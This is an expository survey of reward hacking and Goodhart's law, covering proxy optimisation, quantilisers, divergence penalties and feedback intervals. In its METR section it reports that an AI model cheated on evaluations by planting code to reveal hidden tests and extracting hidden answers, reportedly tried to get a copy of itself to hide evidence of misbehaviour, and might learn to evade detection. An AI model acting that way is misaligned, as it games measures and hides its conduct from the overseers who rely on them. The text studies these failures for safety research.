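In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) call an eventual decline in quality a "structural guarantee" when a simplified score is the target. They report that this decline also occurs in methods that train a language model directly on preferences without a separate reward model, sometimes before the first pass through the data is complete.

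The survey also describes tests of reward models that reason in writing before they give a score. On held-out examples, these did better than reward models that score without reasoning first, but the advantage shrank and often reversed once researchers used the reward models to train another model. This fits extrapolation failure, because held-out examples resemble the training data and the outputs of a heavily optimised model may not. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) similarly argues that results depend on a proxy's accuracy among the best answers rather than its average accuracy.

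The goal is not guaranteed to rise and then fall, however. Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, call this pattern inevitable for a broad class of selection methods that includes best-of-N. But according to *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), their analysis allows four patterns, depending on the conditions: the goal can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. The simplest counterexample is a proxy that scores every answer exactly 10 points too high. It still ranks the answers correctly, so best-of-N does no harm.

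#### How much optimisation the data can support

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, repeated the gold-model design with newer and larger models. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters and their proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000. They used each proxy to pick the best of N answers to each of 128 new questions, with N up to 8,192, and recorded the highest average gold score across all values of N.

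This peak grew roughly as the square root of the logarithm of M. Increasing the data 500-fold, from 600 comparisons to 300,000, raises that quantity by only 40%. For the smallest proxy, the plain logarithm fitted almost equally well, explaining 99.0% of the variation against 99.2% for the square root, so the exact formula remains uncertain there. For both larger proxies, the square root fitted significantly better when the labels were free of noise. Under either formula, each further improvement takes far more data than the last.

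Their theory explains why. If the gold scores of possible answers are independent and normal, with standard deviation σ, the gain is at most

σ · √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

Here K is the divergence the optimiser may use, and p is the chance that a given answer is relevant to a given question. When K is small, the optimiser cannot move far enough to use all the information in the comparisons, but as K grows, the amount of information becomes the limit. If p is 1%, 300,000 comparisons support a divergence of up to about 8.7 nats, and 3 million raise this to only about 11.

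This theory describes the effect of noise. For the case where the bound is nearly reached, Aouad and colleagues use a proxy that gives each answer its expected gold score given the comparisons, much as Smith and Winkler's remedy does. Optimising such a proxy harder never lowers the expected value of the goal. The theory therefore explains why gains level off, but a decline needs another cause, such as a reward model that extrapolates badly. The experiment does not identify that cause, because a curve that levels off and a curve that collapses can have the same peak. It also used no human judges, and it reweighted existing answers instead of training a model by reinforcement learning.

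#### A proxy for good legal answers

Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, trained Qwen3-8B, an openly available language model with about 8 billion parameters, on 16 sets of legal problems with yes-or-no answers. They rewarded the model for the length of its answers and the number of citations and legal terms in them, regardless of whether the answers were correct.

Accuracy on 320 test questions fell from 50%, no better than guessing, to 7.2%, because the model had mostly stopped giving answers. It gave a properly formatted yes or no 90% of the time before training and 11% afterwards. Of the roughly 35 answers it still gave, 66% were correct, compared with 56% before, but 35 answers are too few to show an improvement.

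Whether the goal collapsed depends on how one scores a missing answer. Sahoo and Shenk also tracked a score that gave +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none. The test results imply that this score fell only from about +0.10 to +0.03, because the model gave fewer wrong answers as well as fewer right ones. The score stayed flat near zero during training, so a developer watching it could have missed that the model had become almost useless.

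The model could write at most 256 tokens, and the required answer came at the end. Training rewarded longer text, so the average length rose from 136 tokens early on to about 250, which often left no room for the answer. The answer was not part of the proxy and competed for space with the things the proxy counted, just as well-being competed with revenue in the recommender. Sahoo and Shenk could not tell whether the model had also learned to avoid committing to an answer. Running the trained model with a higher limit would help settle this.

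The result comes from one training run, and it is closer to causal Goodhart than extremal Goodhart because the proxy showed almost no correlation with correctness at any stage of training. Good legal writing may contain many citations, but adding citations does not make an answer correct. *Optimizing the Score* cites a similar case in which a prompt change raised a score for well-explained answers from 23.1% to 80.0% by copying the expected wording. The change did not make the system more precise at identifying defects, which was the actual task.

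### When the system under test cheats

None of these experiments gives good evidence of deliberate exploitation. An evaluation by METR (2026), a non-profit research group that tests AI models, comes closer. METR measures how long a task an AI system can handle. A 50% time horizon is the time people would need for tasks the system completes half the time (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026), not how long the system itself can run.

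In June 2026 METR published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software set-up. METR counts a model as cheating if it exploits faults in the test environment or uses methods that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests it would have to pass. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

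The result depended almost entirely on how METR scored these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Counting a cheating attempt as a failure assumes the model could not do the task honestly, which nobody knows. Counting it as a success credits the model with an ability it did not show. Excluding these attempts left no data for several long tasks that would have been especially informative, and the upper end of the resulting interval is more than five working years of 2,000 hours each. METR considers none of the three figures robust.

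The highest figure is an extrapolation, because it lies far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks to measure anything. The cheating is a second kind of failure, adversarial Goodhart, because the system under test manipulated the measure. Ordinary noise adds to the uncertainty, but it does not explain why the estimate jumps from 11 hours to over 270 when only the treatment of cheating changes.

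It is reasonable, though not certain, to call the cheating deliberate. Planting code to expose a hidden test takes several steps aimed at the test rather than the task, and METR saw the model reason about the evaluation environment. OpenAI had also told METR of incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. But METR notes that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so some attempts may have resulted from unclear rules.

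METR relied instead on benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend to judge what GPT-5.6 Sol could do, and concluded that the model was not far ahead of its competitors. METR adds that it could become more worried if later models misbehaved much less in its tests, because those models might have learned to avoid detection. The rate of detected cheating is itself a proxy that developers have a strong incentive to reduce.

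## Limiting how far a proxy is pushed

A designer who can learn nothing more about the goal can still limit how far the optimiser moves from behaviour she trusts. The early-stopping rule of Karwowski and colleagues does this if she knows the angle between proxy and goal. Other methods start from a base distribution, which gives each possible action a probability. It might describe what a competent employee does in the same job, or what a language model writes before anyone optimises it.

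### Choosing at random from the top fraction

Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed an optimiser called a quantiliser. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that a quantiliser ranks the actions in the base distribution by the proxy and picks one at random from the top fraction q. It samples from the whole base distribution when q is 1 and behaves more like an ordinary maximiser as q approaches 0.

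Let B(a) be the probability of action a in the base distribution and Q(a) its probability under the quantiliser. The top actions have a combined base probability of q, so the quantiliser multiplies each of their probabilities by 1/q and never chooses the others. No action therefore becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before. Now let the error X(a) be harm that the proxy leaves out, and suppose it is never negative. Adding up over all actions gives

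Σ Q(a)·X(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ B(a)·X(a)

A quantiliser samples from the top fraction q of a base distribution of actions, ranked by the proxy, so its expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. If an employee's actions cause a disaster one time in a million, a quantiliser that samples from the top 1% of those actions (q = 0.01) causes one at most one time in 10,000. The rate is that high only if every disastrous action is in the top 1%.

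The designer does not need to know what the disaster is or which actions cause it. MIRI's example is an AI system that trades shares to make money, without regard for whether it crashes the market. If human traders almost never do anything that would cause a crash, a quantiliser based on their behaviour will rarely do so either.

No other strategy with the same guarantee achieves a higher proxy value than a quantiliser. If a strategy makes some action t times as likely as it is in the base distribution, and all the base distribution's harm comes from that action, the strategy multiplies the expected harm by t. To guarantee a factor of at most 1/q, a strategy must therefore make no action more than 1/q times as likely. The highest proxy value under that limit comes from giving the full increase to the top-ranked actions, which is what a quantiliser does.

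The LessWrong post *When to use quantilization* points out that adding a bonus for typical actions to the proxy does not limit expected harm the way quantilization does. The agent still chooses the single action with the highest total of proxy score and bonus. If a person would take that action one time in a billion, the harm it causes can become a billion times as frequent.

### What the bound leaves to the designer

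The designer still has to choose q. Suppose the proxy values in the base distribution are standard normal, and the hidden harm averages 0.01 on the same scale. The goal is then at least the proxy value minus 0.01/q:

| q | Proxy, on average | Harm, at most | Goal, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.01 | −0.01 |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 0.1 | 1.65 |
| 0.03 | 2.27 | 0.33 | 1.93 |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 1 | 1.67 |
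| 0.001 | 3.37 | 10 | −6.63 |

The best guarantee is near q = 0.03, but the designer can only guess the average harm because the proxy leaves it out. If the average harm is actually 0.1, the guarantee at q = 0.03 falls to −1.07.

The derivation also assumes that hidden effects are never good. Suppose half the actions have a hidden benefit of a million and the other half a hidden loss of a million. The base distribution looks harmless because the average effect is zero, but a quantiliser with q = 0.5 might choose only from the losing half. *When to use quantilization* concludes that when hidden effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, only exact imitation has a guarantee. It considers this the right model for a fully general, autonomous task, because actions in such a task can have complex consequences much later. The post leaves open whether any important task suits quantilisers.

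The limit on a quantiliser's harm also limits its success. If a researcher would find a cure for a disease one time in a billion, a quantiliser with q = 0.01 finds it at most one time in ten million. MIRI notes that the method depends heavily on the choice of base distribution. A distribution of ordinary behaviour makes the quantiliser safe but limits it to things people already do fairly often.

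### Repeated decisions

The guarantee covers one decision, and whether the same bound holds over many depends on how the harm arises. Suppose a system makes 100 decisions and quantilises each with q = 0.01. If the harm from each action doesn't depend on earlier actions, the expected total harm is still at most 100 times that of the base distribution.

Quantilising each action separately can fail to prevent harm that builds up over several actions. Suppose a disaster requires ten unusual choices in a row, each of which a person makes 1% of the time, so that a person has a 1 in 10^20 chance of causing it. If those choices have the highest proxy values at every step, the quantiliser makes all ten and is certain to cause the disaster. A contributor to the discussion *Why don't quantilizers also cut off the upper end of the distribution?* similarly points out that a chain of 100 actions, each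 at the 99th percentile, is not a 99th-percentile plan.

One solution is to quantilise whole plans. Drawing one plan from the top 1% keeps the factor at 100 however many decisions the plan contains, but it gives up most of the gain from quantilising each decision separately. If the proxy is the sum of 100 independent, standard normal values, a plan from the top 1% scores about 27 above average, while choosing from the top 1% at each step would score about 267 above.

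*Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to Markov decision processes, a standard model of repeated choice in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. Its algorithm computes the policy, the rule for choosing actions, about as easily as ordinary optimisation would. But it assumes that harms are independent, which excludes disasters that need several steps.

### Limits on best-of-N

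Best-of-N selection has a similar guarantee. It makes no outcome more than N times as likely, because the density given earlier for the winner's rank, N·u^(N−1), is never more than N. The best of 100 candidates therefore has the same worst-case factor as a quantiliser with q = 0.01, but its average proxy value is slightly lower, at 2.51 standard deviations above the mean compared with the quantiliser's 2.67.

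An engineer can imitate a quantiliser by drawing 1,000 candidates and picking one at random from the top ten. Each candidate has at most a one-in-ten chance of being picked, so no outcome becomes more than 1,000/10 = 100 times as likely as in a single draw. With 10,000 candidates she would pick from the top 100, and the limit would still be 100. In ordinary best-of-N, the limit grows with the number of candidates.

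In the earlier example, where one item in 1,000 had a proxy value 20 too high, the best of 10,000 had an average goal value of 1.5. A random pick from the top 1% has an average goal value of 2.4, slightly more than best-of-N achieves at any pool size up to 10,000. The choice of q, the top fraction to sample from, still matters because the top 0.1% consists entirely of faulty items, with an average goal value of 0.

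Skipping the top 0.1% in this example and choosing from the next 0.9% would raise the average to 2.7, but this requires knowing that the faults are concentrated at the very top and roughly how common they are. Quantilisation involves no assumption about where the harm lies, and without one there is no reason to exclude the highest-ranked actions. Gui and colleagues suggest a further limit, which is not to go beyond the largest pool tested, but following this advice requires some measurements of the goal.

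### The KL penalty

Engineers who train language models on human feedback usually limit optimisation with a penalty on KL divergence. The system maximises

E[U] − β · KL(P‖B)

where P is the distribution of its outputs, B is the distribution before training and β sets the strength of the penalty. If a best distribution exists, it multiplies the probability of each output by a factor proportional to e^(U/β). With β = 1, an output that scores 3 points higher than another gains a factor of e³, or about 20, relative to it.

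The penalty should keep the system close to outputs on which the proxy is reliable. Kwa and colleagues prove in the first four theorems of their paper that whether it does so depends on the tail of the proxy's errors.

Theorem 1 says that if a quantity has a heavy tail, some distribution raises its average above any chosen level while keeping the KL divergence below any chosen limit. Suppose the chance that the error X exceeds t is t^(−3), for t of at least 1. The average error is then 1.5, and an error above 10,000 has a probability of one in 10^12. Now raise that probability to 0.001 and scale down everything else slightly. Errors above 10,000 average 15,000, so the change adds 0.001 × 15,000 = 15 to the average. The divergence is

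0.001 · ln(0.001 / 10^(−12)) + 0.999 · ln(0.999) ≈ 0.0207 − 0.0010 ≈ 0.02 nats

Going further into the tail produces the same gain with an even smaller KL divergence. Raising the probability of an error above one million to 1 in 100,000 also adds about 15 to the average proxy score, with a divergence of about 0.0003 nats. In both cases, nearly all the outputs are as good as before, and the rest have huge errors. If the outputs with huge errors have ordinary goal values, the average proxy score rises by about 15 without any improvement in the goal.

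Theorem 2 covers light tails, where a limit on KL divergence also limits how much the average can rise. Any rise shrinks to zero as the divergence does. For a standard normal quantity, a divergence of 0.02 nats can raise the average by at most √(2 × 0.02) = 0.2.

Theorem 3 applies the first result to language models. A language model adds one token at a time, and the reward model scores only the finished text. Kwa and colleagues raise the probabilities of the texts with extreme scores, then adjust the next-token probabilities to match. The resulting model has an arbitrarily high average score and an arbitrarily small divergence at each token.

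According to Theorem 4, if goal and error are independent and light-tailed, and the goal has no upper limit, then the expected goal grows without limit as β falls to zero. The printed proof assumes this conclusion in its last step. The claim is also too broad, because with exponential errors no best distribution exists once β is small enough.

The result holds if both tails are lighter than every exponential. The factor e^(U/β) equals e^(V/β) times e^(X/β), so the penalised optimum reweights goal and error separately. The goal's distribution therefore changes exactly as it would if the optimiser targeted the goal directly.

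These theorems show that bad distributions exist, not that training finds them. For example, suppose a system produced the highest-scoring text that Kwa and colleagues found for the Starling reward model, and did so 1% of the time. Its average score would rise by only about 0.02, while its divergence would rise by more than 13 nats because the text is so improbable to begin with. Selecting high-scoring outputs would raise the average score far more for the same divergence.

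Kwa and colleagues think a cap on KL divergence would probably leave the goal near its starting level if errors did have heavy tails. They imagine a system that can adjust the quality of its ordinary answers, how often it exploits an error and how large those errors are. Once the errors are huge, exploiting them less often would lower the proxy much more than giving worse ordinary answers would. The system therefore uses its limited divergence to exploit errors rather than to improve its ordinary answers.

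Capping each output's score removes the heavy tail. With a cap of 10, a change that affects one output in 1,000 can add at most 0.01 to the average. But the cap also removes any reason to pursue real successes above it. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a share-trading agent, for which a few huge gains or losses may matter more than everything else.

### Chi-squared divergence

KL divergence is a poor guide to rare harm because it grows only with the logarithm of the change in probability. The chi-squared divergence grows with the change itself:

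χ²(P‖B) = Σ P(x) · ( P(x)/B(x) − 1 )

The two measures rank some familiar changes in opposite orders:

| Change to the base distribution | Largest increase in any outcome's probability | KL divergence (nats) | Chi-squared divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pick from the top 1% | 100 times | 4.6 | 99 |
| Best of 100 | 100 times | 3.6 | 49 |
| Errors above 10,000 raised to a probability of 0.001 | A billion times | 0.02 | 1,000,000 |

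Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, prove a bound that uses chi-squared divergence and needs no assumption that goal and error are independent. Let r be the correlation between proxy and goal in the base distribution, which must be positive. Measure each gain in standard deviations of that distribution. Then

gain in goal ≥ (1/r) · ( gain in proxy − √((1 − r²) · χ²) )

The proof splits the proxy, in standard units, into r times the goal and a remainder that is uncorrelated with the goal and has variance 1 − r². Optimisation can raise the proxy through either part. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a change with divergence χ² can raise the average remainder by at most √((1 − r²)·χ²). Any further gain in the proxy must come from the goal.

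Suppose the proxy is normally distributed and has a correlation of 0.9 with the goal. Choosing from the top 10% raises the proxy by 1.75 standard deviations and has a chi-squared divergence of 9, so the goal is guaranteed to rise by at least (1.75 − 0.44 × 3)/0.9, or about 0.5 standard deviations. For the top 1%, this lower bound falls to −1.9, so a gain is no longer guaranteed. Raising the correlation to 0.99 brings the bound for the top 1% up to 1.3. If the proxy and goal are jointly normal, the true gain from the top 1% is 2.4 even at a correlation of 0.9, far above the bound.

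Its assumptions are also hard to check, because the correlation has to include rare outcomes, which a sample usually misses. In the one-in-1,000 example, the true correlation is about 0.85, but a sample of 100 items has a 90% chance of containing no faulty ones and showing a perfect correlation. The penalty strength that Laidlaw and colleagues derive is proportional to √(1 − r²), so a designer who trusted such a perfect correlation would apply no penalty.

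The bound also covers only outcomes that have some probability in the base distribution. For a farmer who has never spread more than one bag of fertiliser, it doesn't cover spreading 40. A designer who applies the bound avoids this kind of extremal failure by staying within the base distribution, but gives up any outcomes outside it.

#### Penalising where actions lead

An agent that makes many decisions can stay close to the base policy at every step and still reach very different states. In the insulin simulation that Pan and colleagues used, one policy gave only slightly less insulin at a time than the base policy, but the patients' glucose levels moved far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore penalise divergence from the base policy's occupancy measure, which is how often an agent is in each state and takes each action there. They prove that almost every penalty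 based only on action probabilities fails to guarantee an improvement in the goal.

They tested the penalties in three of the simulations from Pan and colleagues. The table shows the median performance on the goal over five training runs. Numbers closer to zero are better.

| Training method | Traffic (thousands) | Epidemic | Insulin (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
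| Proxy without a penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 |
| Chi-squared penalty on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 |
| KL penalty on occupancy | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 |
| Chi-squared penalty on occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
| Trained on the goal itself | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

Every penalty prevented the collapse. In the epidemic and insulin simulations, penalties on occupancy improved on the base policy, while penalties on actions made no real improvement. The choice between KL and chi-squared mattered less. In a language model test where a larger reward model represented the goal, the base model scored 16.37, and training without a penalty lowered the score to 9.16. Training with the KL penalty gave 16.81 and with the chi-squared penalty 16.94, but the KL results varied by about 0.27 between runs, so the difference between the two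 penalties may be due to chance.

The figures for each method come from the penalty strength that did best on the goal. A designer who cannot measure the goal could not choose the strength that way. The chi-squared and occupancy penalties had a practical advantage here, because they worked over a wider range of strengths.

### Maximising a lower bound

Laidlaw and colleagues turn their inequality into a training objective, so their system in effect maximises a lower bound on the goal. Engineers call this approach pessimistic optimisation. It is common in offline design, where someone must propose a new design, such as a molecule or an aircraft wing, from a fixed set of tested ones and without further tests. A model fitted to those tests predicts how well any design will work, but searching for the highest prediction is subject to the optimiser's curse.

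A pessimistic search subtracts a margin for uncertainty from each prediction and maximises the result, L(x). Suppose L(x) is never above the true value V(x). If the search chooses x′ and the best design is x*, then

V(x′) ≥ L(x′) ≥ L(x*)

The chosen design is therefore worse than the best one by at most V(x*) − L(x*), the gap at the best design. Large uncertainty about other designs does no harm, because the search avoids them. The method misses excellent designs that are unlike anything in the data, and it assumes the data include something close to a good design.

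Arbital's example of ten actions, in which the bad actions had the noisiest estimates, shows the benefit of subtracting a margin for uncertainty. The highest estimate among the bad actions averages about $96, against $12 among the good ones. Subtracting two standard deviations, which is $200 for the bad actions and $4 for the good ones, lowers these estimates to about −$104 and $8, so the chooser takes a good action.

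However, the margin must be wide enough. Suppose the farmer believes that his harvest follows x − cx² and that c is between 0 and 0.1. In the worst case, the harvest is x − 0.1x², which is highest at five bags, so he spreads five and expects at least 2.5 tonnes. The true c is 0.05, so he gets 3.75 tonnes. If he had thought that c was at most 0.02, he would have spread 25 bags, expected at least 12.5 tonnes and lost 6.25.

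Offline reinforcement learning applies the same idea to a system that learns only from recorded decisions, such as past medical treatments. The system cannot try new decisions and measure again after each step, as a trust-region method would, so many offline algorithms keep the learned policy close to the recorded behaviour. Laidlaw and colleagues leave open whether these algorithms would also prevent failures caused by a wrong proxy. They note that offline learning suffers from missing data, whereas the problem they study is a reward that measures the wrong thing.

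One common way to account for uncertainty in a proxy is to train several reward models and use the lowest of their scores. This guards against errors on which the models disagree, but not against errors they share. If all the models were trained on the same comparisons and learned from them to favour longer answers, even the lowest score for a very long answer will be too high.

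## How fast feedback must be to correct a proxy

Limits on optimisation suit a designer who can learn nothing more about the goal. Most people who rely on a proxy can learn more, because they see the results and change the proxy when it stops working. A shop that pays its staff per sale will notice when customers start returning goods, and it can then pay only for sales that aren't returned. Thomas Kwa, the first author of the heavy-tail theorems, wrote in an online discussion that Goodhart's law is common and that "most things only work because we can observe our metrics", see when they stop tracking what we care about, and improve them.

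If he is right, a flawed proxy does little harm as long as someone corrects it in time. The time available depends on how fast the optimiser moves and how far it can go before the proxy stops tracking the true goal.

### Replacing the proxy at regular intervals

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved a version of this claim. In their non-interactive model, an optimiser with a fixed proxy eventually minimises every attribute the proxy omits. In the interactive version, the principal sees the state of the world at regular intervals and can keep the proxy, replace it or switch the optimiser off. The time between these checks is the feedback interval.

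This alone does not guarantee a gain. According to their Proposition 3, the best worst-case strategy is to switch the optimiser off at once, which yields a gain of zero. An optimiser that maximises only revenue might raise it slightly while destroying a great deal of well-being. The model sets no limit on how fast this could happen, so no feedback interval is short enough to rule it out.

They therefore assume an "efficient" robot, one that does not waste resources. Formally, a change is efficient if no other possible change achieves at least the same proxy value while moving at least one attribute less and none more. In the recommender example, revenue, engagement, diversity and well-being start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, and their squares may add up to at most 100. Raising revenue to 1.1 uses 0.21 of the budget, which the system can free by lowering well-being from 7 to 6.985. Utility then rises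 by 0.085. The assumption rules out cutting well-being to zero for the same increase in revenue, which would lower utility by 6.9.

This is a strong assumption. A system that gains nothing from well-being has no reason either to waste it or to conserve it. A factory may dump its waste in a river even when proper disposal would cost almost nothing.

Theorem 3 shows how to choose a proxy that works for a while with an efficient optimiser. The designer includes the J attributes with the highest sensitivity, which is the utility an attribute yields per unit of budget. Her proxy is her true utility function with all other attributes fixed at their current values. If the J highest sensitivities are strictly higher than the rest, there is a region around the current state in which any efficient change that raises the proxy also raises utility.

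The proof compares how much utility a unit of budget produces when spent on different attributes. An efficient optimiser moves budget only from omitted attributes to included ones. At the recommender's starting point, this exchange gains seven times as much utility as it loses. The ratio falls only gradually as the state changes, so the exchange stays worthwhile for some distance. The net gain grows in proportion to the distance moved, while the error from treating the sensitivities as constant grows with the square of that distance, so the gain exceeds the error close enough to the start.

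Between two checks, the optimiser can travel at most its speed multiplied by the feedback interval. Proposition 4 follows directly. Each round improves utility if

speed × feedback interval ≤ distance over which the proxy is locally right

The designer then works out the sensitivities again, chooses a new proxy and lets the optimiser continue. If the optimiser becomes ten times faster, the designer needs to check it ten times as often. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe this as a requirement that the robot not change the world too quickly for people to react.

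Under the theorem, a designer needs to know only what matters most at present rather than the whole goal, which is easier but still demanding. The recommender's designer left out well-being because she could hardly measure it, yet she now has to know how much a little more of it would be worth. The theorem also proves that a safe distance exists but doesn't give its length. The optimiser must not interfere with her ability to change the proxy.

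### The recommender against the clock

For the recommender, the safe distance can be calculated. On the path in the earlier recommender table, the system's state moves along an arc. Let a be the angle along that arc. Revenue and engagement are then each 7.07·sin a, diversity and well-being are each 7.07·cos a, and utility is

V = 20·cos(a − 45°)

The system starts at 8.1°, where utility is 16. Utility peaks at 45°, falls back to 16 at 81.9° and ends at 14.1 at 90°, where diversity and well-being are zero.

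| Speed of the optimiser | Best point | All gain lost | Diversity and well-being at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1° a day | Day 37 | Day 74 | Day 82 |
| 10° a day | Day 3.7 | Day 7.4 | Day 8.2 |

Suppose the designer measures utility once a week and stops the system if utility has fallen since the previous check. At 1° a day, she sees utility climb to 19.99 on day 35 and slip to 19.92 on day 42, so she stops with almost all the utility she could have gained. At 10° a day, she measures 16.8 at the first check, which is above the starting value of 16, so she lets the system continue and measures 14.1 at the next. Her first measurement was accurate, but she could not tell from it that utility had already peaked.

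Under this stopping rule, the system can overshoot the peak by at most one and a half times the distance it covers between checks. With 7° between checks, it loses at most 0.33 units of utility. With 14°, it loses at most 1.3, about four times as much, because the top of the curve is rounded and the loss grows roughly with the square of the overshoot. The loss is the same whether the distance doubled because the system became faster or because the checks became rarer.

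The safe distance also shrinks as the system improves. From an angle a below 45°, utility stays above its current level until the system has moved another 90° − 2a. This distance is 74° at the start, 10° when a is 40° and 2° when a is 44°. A schedule of checks that was safe early in a project can therefore become too slow later, even though the optimiser has not sped up. The late steps risk little here because utility is nearly flat around its peak, but they would risk more if utility fell sharply just past the peak.

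### Holding everything else still

Theorem 3 doesn't help when the J + 1 most sensitive attributes are equally sensitive, which can happen far from the best state. Suppose the recommender's four attributes start at 1, 1, 1 and 9.8. The first three are equally sensitive, and a proxy with two attributes has to leave out one of them. The optimiser might then raise revenue by reducing diversity rather than well-being, which lowers utility from the first step.

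Proposition 5 avoids this by also requiring the optimiser to hold every attribute outside the proxy constant. The designer includes only the most sensitive attribute and the least sensitive one, then chooses again at the next check. From the same starting point, the process could run as follows:

| Round | Attributes traded | Revenue, engagement, diversity, well-being | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
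| Start | | 1, 1, 1, 9.8 | 12.8 |
| 1 | Revenue and well-being | 7, 1, 1, 7 | 16 |
| 2 | Engagement and well-being | 7, 5, 1, 5 | 18 |
| 3 | Revenue and diversity | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 20 |

Utility converges to the best possible value (Proposition 5). When the budget is fully used and all sensitivities are equal, no small exchange can raise utility. No larger rearrangement can raise it either, because the model has costs rising at least proportionally and benefits at most proportionally. The printed proof swaps the symbols for utility and cost in two lines, but the argument works once they are corrected.

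Slow feedback does no damage in this version. The robot holds all other attributes fixed, so the proxy and utility rise and fall together, and a long interval between rounds of feedback only delays the next round. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that this constraint is hard to impose, because the robot must leave a large and unknown set of attributes alone.

### Corrections based on old information

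In all these results, the designer sees the current state at each check. If her information is old, correcting more strongly can make things worse.

Let x(k) be the distance between the system and its best setting at check k. The designer can move the setting back as well as forward, and at each check she corrects a fraction g of the deviation in her latest report, which is d checks old:

x(k+1) = x(k) − g·x(k−d)

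With g = 1, she corrects the whole reported deviation each time. The table shows what happens if the system has been 10° too far along for some time.

| Check | No delay | Delay of one check | Delay of two checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | −10 | −10 |
| 3 | 0 | −10 | −20 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | −20 |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | −10 |
| 6 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| 8 | 0 | −10 | 40 |

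Without delay, one correction is enough. With a delay of one check, the second report still shows the deviation she has already removed, so she corrects for it again and the system swings back and forth forever. With a delay of two checks, each swing is larger than the last.

The largest g for which the swings die out follows from the borderline case, in which they keep the same size. Such a swing has the form x(k) = e^(iθk), where θ is the part of its cycle it completes between checks. Putting this into the equation and dividing by e^(iθk) gives

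e^(iθ) − 1 = −g·e^(−iθd)

The two sides are complex numbers, so both their lengths and their directions must match. The left side has length 2·sin(θ/2) and direction θ/2 + π/2. The right side has length g and direction π − θd. Equal directions require θ = π/(2d+1), which gives the smallest g at which steady swings are possible, and equal lengths then give the limit:

g < 2·sin( π / (2(2d+1)) )

To approach the best setting without any overshoot, she has to be more cautious still, with g no higher than d^d/(d+1)^(d+1).

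| Delay, in checks | Swings die out if g is below | No overshoot if g is at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 0.15 | 0.035 |

Keeping g low to avoid overshoot lets the system drift further if the optimiser keeps pushing between checks. If the optimiser adds a fixed amount to x between checks, the system settles where the correction equals the push, at a deviation of push/g. For a recommender with daily checks and reports two days old, avoiding overshoot means a g of at most 0.148. A push of 1° a day then leaves the system 6.8° past its best angle, which lowers utility only slightly. A push of 10° a day would need a deviation of 67.5° before the correction balanced it, but diversity and well-being reach zero at 45° past the best angle, so the correction never balances the push. The designer does better with g = 0.4, where a system that starts at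 the best angle drifts to 38° past it and then settles at about 25°, with a utility of 18.1. Without any delay, she could have used g = 1 and held the deviation at 10°, for a utility of 19.7.

### Trust regions

Engineers have a method that adjusts the distance between checks automatically. They often have a detailed simulation that is accurate but expensive, and a cheap approximation, called a surrogate model, that is reliable only near designs they have already checked. Alexandrov, Dennis and colleagues (1998), in *A Trust Region Framework for Managing the Use of Approximation Models*, set out how to optimise the surrogate without being misled by it. Each round has the same steps:

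1. Build a surrogate that has the same value and the same slope as the detailed model at the current design.
2. Find the design that the surrogate rates best within a certain distance of the current one. This distance is the trust radius.
3. Run the detailed model on that design and divide the actual improvement by the predicted improvement.
4. Adopt the new design if it is a real improvement, and otherwise keep the old one.
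5. Reduce the radius if the ratio is low, typically below 0.10. Enlarge it if the ratio is high, typically above 0.75. In between, leave it about the same.

The farmer who measured his progress in bags of fertiliser could have used this method. His extra harvest is x − 0.05x², and his surrogate is a straight line with the correct slope at the amount he currently spreads. He could learn the slope by giving a small plot slightly more. Starting from one bag with a trust radius of two, and doubling or halving the radius when the rule calls for it, he would proceed as follows:

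| Trial | Bags | Predicted gain | Actual gain | Ratio | What he does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 3 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 0.89 | Accepts, radius becomes 4 |
| 2 | 3 to 7 | 2.8 | 2.0 | 0.71 | Accepts, radius stays 4 |
| 3 | 7 to 11 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.33 | Accepts, radius stays 4 |
| 4 | 11 to 7 | 0.4 | −0.4 | −1 | Rejects, radius becomes 2 |
| 5 | 11 to 9 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | Rejects, radius becomes 1 |
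| 6 | 11 to 10 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.5 | Accepts |

He ends at ten bags, the best amount, and never goes more than one bag beyond it. His proxy is still a straight line, the same kind that would have led him to 40 bags and a loss of 40 tonnes. He avoids that loss because he draws a new line from each accepted amount and uses the harvest to decide how far to follow it.

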